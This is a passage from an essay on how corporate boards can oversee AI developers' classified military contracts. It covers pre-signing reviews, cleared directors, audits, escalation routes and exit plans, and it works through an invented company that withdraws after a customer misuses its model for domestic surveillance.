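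| Outside auditor | The same evidence, plus access to the network | A firm with clearances | A second opinion | The firm fears losing its fees or its access |
| Escalation route | A report from a cleared employee | A cleared director or lawyer | An investigation and a warning to the board | Employees fear losing their clearances |
| Exit plan | A trigger that the board set beforehand | The chief executive and the board | Suspension or withdrawal | Nobody has tested it |

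A company can set up the reserved decisions, the review and much of the exit plan alone. It needs the agency's cooperation for most of the rest, because the agency controls clearances, access to its network and what people may reveal about it. The best time to ask for that cooperation is before the company signs the contract, when it can still refuse.

### Decisions the board keeps for itself

A list of events is a better way to choose which military contracts reach the board than a dollar threshold, which can miss important contracts that start small. OpenAI's 2025 agreement began with only about $2 million. The list should include the first use on a classified network, any clause that permits all lawful uses, and any change or exception to a red line.

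The list should also include any changes the government requests to safety settings. Google has agreed to make such changes, while OpenAI says it controls its own settings. Yet Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that both companies say they have the same red lines. A board that voted only on red lines could approve either contract without noticing that the two differ on safety settings.

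For each vote, the board should record who decided and who objected beforehand, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. They warn that the record is useless if staff log objections only after the decision, because it shows that someone listened but not that the objection could have changed anything. They would also judge a decision by what people knew at the time. Judging by outcomes would teach managers to avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who protects his record by turning away the sickest patients.

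### The review before signing

Under Turner's framework, reviewers would have ten business days to assess a contract that might involve targeting or profiling, and could take ten more. If they raised no objection by then, the company could sign. Contracts for work such as translation or maintenance would start immediately, and reviewers would look at them within 15 business days.

The reviewers could not block a contract. If they found that a contract crossed a red line, the chief scientist or the chief executive could go ahead anyway but would have to explain why in writing. An annual report to the company's AI staff would include the number of these overrides.

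Six of the seven reviewers could also send a finding to a board committee, or five if the finding concerned targeting. Turner writes that he included this clause partly as something to give up in negotiations. That is a sensible tactic for an employee trying to persuade executives, but the clause is one of the most valuable in the plan for directors, because without it they would hear about an override only if the person who made it chose to tell them. A board designing its own system should get automatic notice of every override.

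Turner would also respond to an any-lawful-use clause by asking for the legal memoranda that justify the planned uses. Agencies seem unlikely to hand these over, but if an agency refuses, the directors at least know that they are taking its view of the law on trust.

### Cleared directors and unclassified reports

Lockheed Martin already has a committee of directors with clearances. At an AI developer, two cleared directors would be much better than one, because each could check the other's account. Turner would clear only two or three of his seven reviewers, so that most could speak without worrying about secrecy. If the uncleared members doubted a cleared member's summary, they could ask another cleared person, perhaps from outside the company, to write a second one.

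Turner argues that these summaries belong to the company and that the government has no authority to classify them. This is probably too optimistic, because secrecy rules cover a paraphrase of classified information, whoever writes it. Even the sentence "the agency is breaking the surveillance limit" might be classified. Turner partly allows for this by offering reviewers an outside lawyer and letting them stay silent if the lawyer confirms a real legal risk.

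Agreeing on the wording of reports to the board before signing the contract would be safer. The agency could accept a quarterly form that lists each contract limit and gives one of four answers for each: complies, needs changes, does not comply, or could not assess. The form could also include a few numbers, such as the share of alerts read by cleared staff. "Could not assess" may be the most important answer, because it keeps directors from mistaking a lack of access for compliance.

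### Auditors and the escalation route

Internal audit is a team inside the company that checks whether its controls work and reports to the board rather than to the chief executive. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains the team's role using a model common in finance. Staff who build and sell the product manage its risks, specialists in areas such as law and security support and challenge those staff, and internal auditors check both groups.

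Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention and financial results. These studies come from other industries, and well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. Schuett also warns that managers can capture the auditors, and that the results depend on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice.

AI companies promise little in this area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. The median score for risk governance was 20 percent, but a company that copied the best practice of each competitor would have scored 75 percent. The scores measure written policies, so some companies may do more than they promise.

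An internal auditor without a clearance could check whether engineers ran the promised tests on the model they delivered and whether the right person approved each exception. An auditor with a clearance and the agency's permission could also read a sample of alerts.

An outside auditor would need the same permission. Turner suggests a neutral auditor that the company and the agency choose together. Government evaluators may not be independent enough for this role. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center were informally reporting to the White House.

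Cleared employees also need someone they may lawfully tell about a problem. In Turner's plan, they could go to a cleared reviewer or cleared compliance staff, who would assess the report within ten business days. Employees could also ask whether their own project complied, and refuse to keep working on it if leaders had overridden a finding. An agency could still remove an employee's access, so the contract should require it to explain each removal to a cleared director.

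An ethics board could be another contact for whistleblowers, but Schuett and colleagues stress that employees have to know about it and trust it. Google closed an outside AI council one week after announcing it, because people objected to some of its members. An extra oversight body can also make other teams less careful if they assume it will catch their mistakes.

### The exit plan

Turner would require the company to have the technical ability to suspend any user within 72 hours. If an agency blocked the company's monitoring, the company would suspend service within 15 days unless it regained access. If a full suspension would endanger people, the company could restrict only some functions while it investigated.

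His strictest rule applies to networks where the developer can neither monitor nor suspend the model. On those networks, the company would supply only narrow models, for jobs such as translation, on licenses that expire after 12 months. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have supplied Claude through Palantir for most intelligence work. The rule would prevent many of the problems that directors otherwise have to detect, but the company would lose the business to any competitor willing to sell without it.

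The plan should also cover how long the agency needs to replace the model, how much revenue the company could lose, and what its lawyers would do if the government retaliated.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a two-page safety accord on "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI. The accord includes several of these parts. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives findings from both the team and the auditor. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

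In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The promise about directors is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that January date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

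Published accounts of the accord don't mention classified networks or limits on what customers may do. They also mention no exception for government customers, so a classified deployment might fall under the accord's general language about deploying frontier models. But the controls concern how a model behaves, such as whether it helps with chemical weapons or breaks into computer systems, so an auditor could find that a company fully complied while an agency used its model to track Americans. The accounts also don't mention clearances for auditors or a right to enter an agency's network.

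The officials running the process also have a conflict of interest. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that met with the companies, and Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair. Intelligence and defense agencies have good reason to want reliable models, but much less reason to want suppliers checking how the agencies use them. Microsoft and Amazon, which also supply AI for classified networks, are not among the six signatories.

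A board could still build on the accord. Once a committee receives auditors' reports directly, the directors can pass a resolution extending the committee's work to classified contracts.

### One contract over 18 months

Suppose Larkfield, an invented Delaware company, sells its model directly to a military command. Two of Larkfield's seven directors have security clearances, and the company's own cleared staff run the safeguards on the network.

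| Date | What happens | What uncleared directors learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The sales team proposes a two-year, $60 million contract for all lawful uses except domestic surveillance | The price and draft terms | The missions involved |
| February 24 | The board approves it 6–1, on conditions | The reviewers' objections | The command's legal advice |
| April 5 | Larkfield signs | The final unclassified terms | Which offices will use the model |
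| July 15 | The first quarterly report arrives | "Complies" | What users asked the model |
| September 20 | Internal audit reports that three reviewers read 700 of the 18,000 alerts each week | Those numbers | What the alerts concern |
| February 8, 2028 | A cleared engineer sees an office searching purchased phone records for people in a US city, and tells a cleared director | Nothing yet | The whole incident |
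| February 14 | The board holds a special meeting | "Does not comply" with the surveillance limit | The city, the purpose and the number of people |
| February 25 | Larkfield suspends the office | The command denies any breach | The command's detailed explanation |
| May 8 | An outside auditor finds similar searches at another office | A second "does not comply" | Whether the two offices worked together |
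| May 12 | The board votes 5–2 to withdraw on 60 days' notice | The likely cost | Which operations rely on the model |
| July 11 | Access ends | The model is off the network | What replaced it |

The review improved the contract before anyone signed it. Reviewers noticed that the draft banned only "intentional" surveillance, and the board made its approval conditional on removing that word. It also demanded a quarterly report, a right to suspend a single office within 72 hours, and an outside auditor. The command accepted the report but insisted on ten days' notice for a suspension, and it would not admit the auditor until the second year. The chief executive took these changes back to the board, which accepted them.

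The September audit was the directors' best chance to catch the misuse early. They approved nine more reviewers, but only two had received clearances by February. They could have asked the command to limit the number of users until the others arrived, but nobody suggested it. A court would probably not treat the unread alerts as a red flag, because the alerts did not show that Larkfield was breaking the law and the directors were trying to fix the problem. The oversight was still poor, and the engineer found the searches by luck.

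The minutes of the February meeting might read:

> All seven directors attended. A cleared director reported that the deployment does not comply with the limit on domestic surveillance and that she considers the breach serious. Secrecy rules prevented her from describing it further. A director asked whether Larkfield itself was breaking any law. The general counsel, who holds a clearance, has found no violation by Larkfield so far and will give a final answer by February 18. One director objected that ten days' notice would allow the searches to continue. The general counsel advised that the contract permits no faster suspension. The board voted 7–0 to give notice tomorrow, to hold that office's invoices until the general counsel reports, and to remove from Larkfield's website the statement that it verifies customers' compliance.

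A judge could see from these minutes that the warning reached the board in six days, that the directors asked about the company's own legal position, and that they stopped a public claim they could no longer support. If the secretary had written only that "the board received an update on government business," a shareholder could argue that the directors had ignored the warning, even though they had done the same things.

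Turner would have a company lawyer attend his reviewers' discussions to keep the records privileged, meaning that opponents in court could not obtain them. A lawyer's presence alone does not guarantee privilege, and Delaware courts sometimes let shareholders see privileged documents for good cause. Directors should therefore assume that a judge may read what they write.

The vote in May was harder. The general counsel warned that the government might designate Larkfield a supply chain risk, as it had Anthropic. The two directors who voted against withdrawal argued that Larkfield's staff were the only outsiders who could notice the searches, and that the next supplier might not look. The majority replied that Larkfield had now found the same breach twice and that the command still claimed it was allowed. Both positions are reasonable, and the minutes should record them.

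The uncleared directors never learned whether the searches were legal or whether they harmed anyone.

### Is it only paperwork?

A company can get much of the legal benefit of board oversight from a system that catches no problems. Boeing's safety committee met regularly before a panel blew off one of its aircraft, and those meetings later helped the directors win in court.

No published study appears to have tested any part of this system on a classified AI deployment. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty older mechanisms, including football referees and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule. That is a good reason to start small, but the comparison is limited because referees and factory workers can see what they are judging, which directors may be unable to do in a classified deployment.

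Directors can test whether their oversight system works. Engineers could copy the deployment onto an unclassified network, enter a forbidden request, and time how long the warning takes to reach the committee. Staff could also practice suspending one office's access. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone objected. If none have changed after two years, the reviewers are probably not influencing decisions.

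These tests would not reveal an agency that deliberately hides what it is doing. A board that thinks this is likely should refuse the sale or supply only a narrow model.

### Does it slow urgent military work?

Under this system, directors would vote on contracts and red lines, never on individual missions or prompts, so a commander in a crisis would not have to wait for a board that meets a few times a year. Turner's review would take at most 20 business days, which is short for an agreement that may last two years. Rushing a contract can also waste time, as when OpenAI had to renegotiate its surveillance terms within three days of signing.

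Some requests are urgent, such as a new use that an agency needs during a war. The board could authorize two directors to approve a temporary exception within hours. The exception would expire after 14 days unless the full board confirmed it. The board should decide in advance which red lines the two directors may not waive.

The objection is strongest against suspension, which could take a tool away from people under fire. Larkfield's contract reduced that danger by requiring ten days' notice and letting the company suspend one office at a time. But the notice period also meant the office could keep searching Americans' phone records for ten more days after the board learned of the searches.
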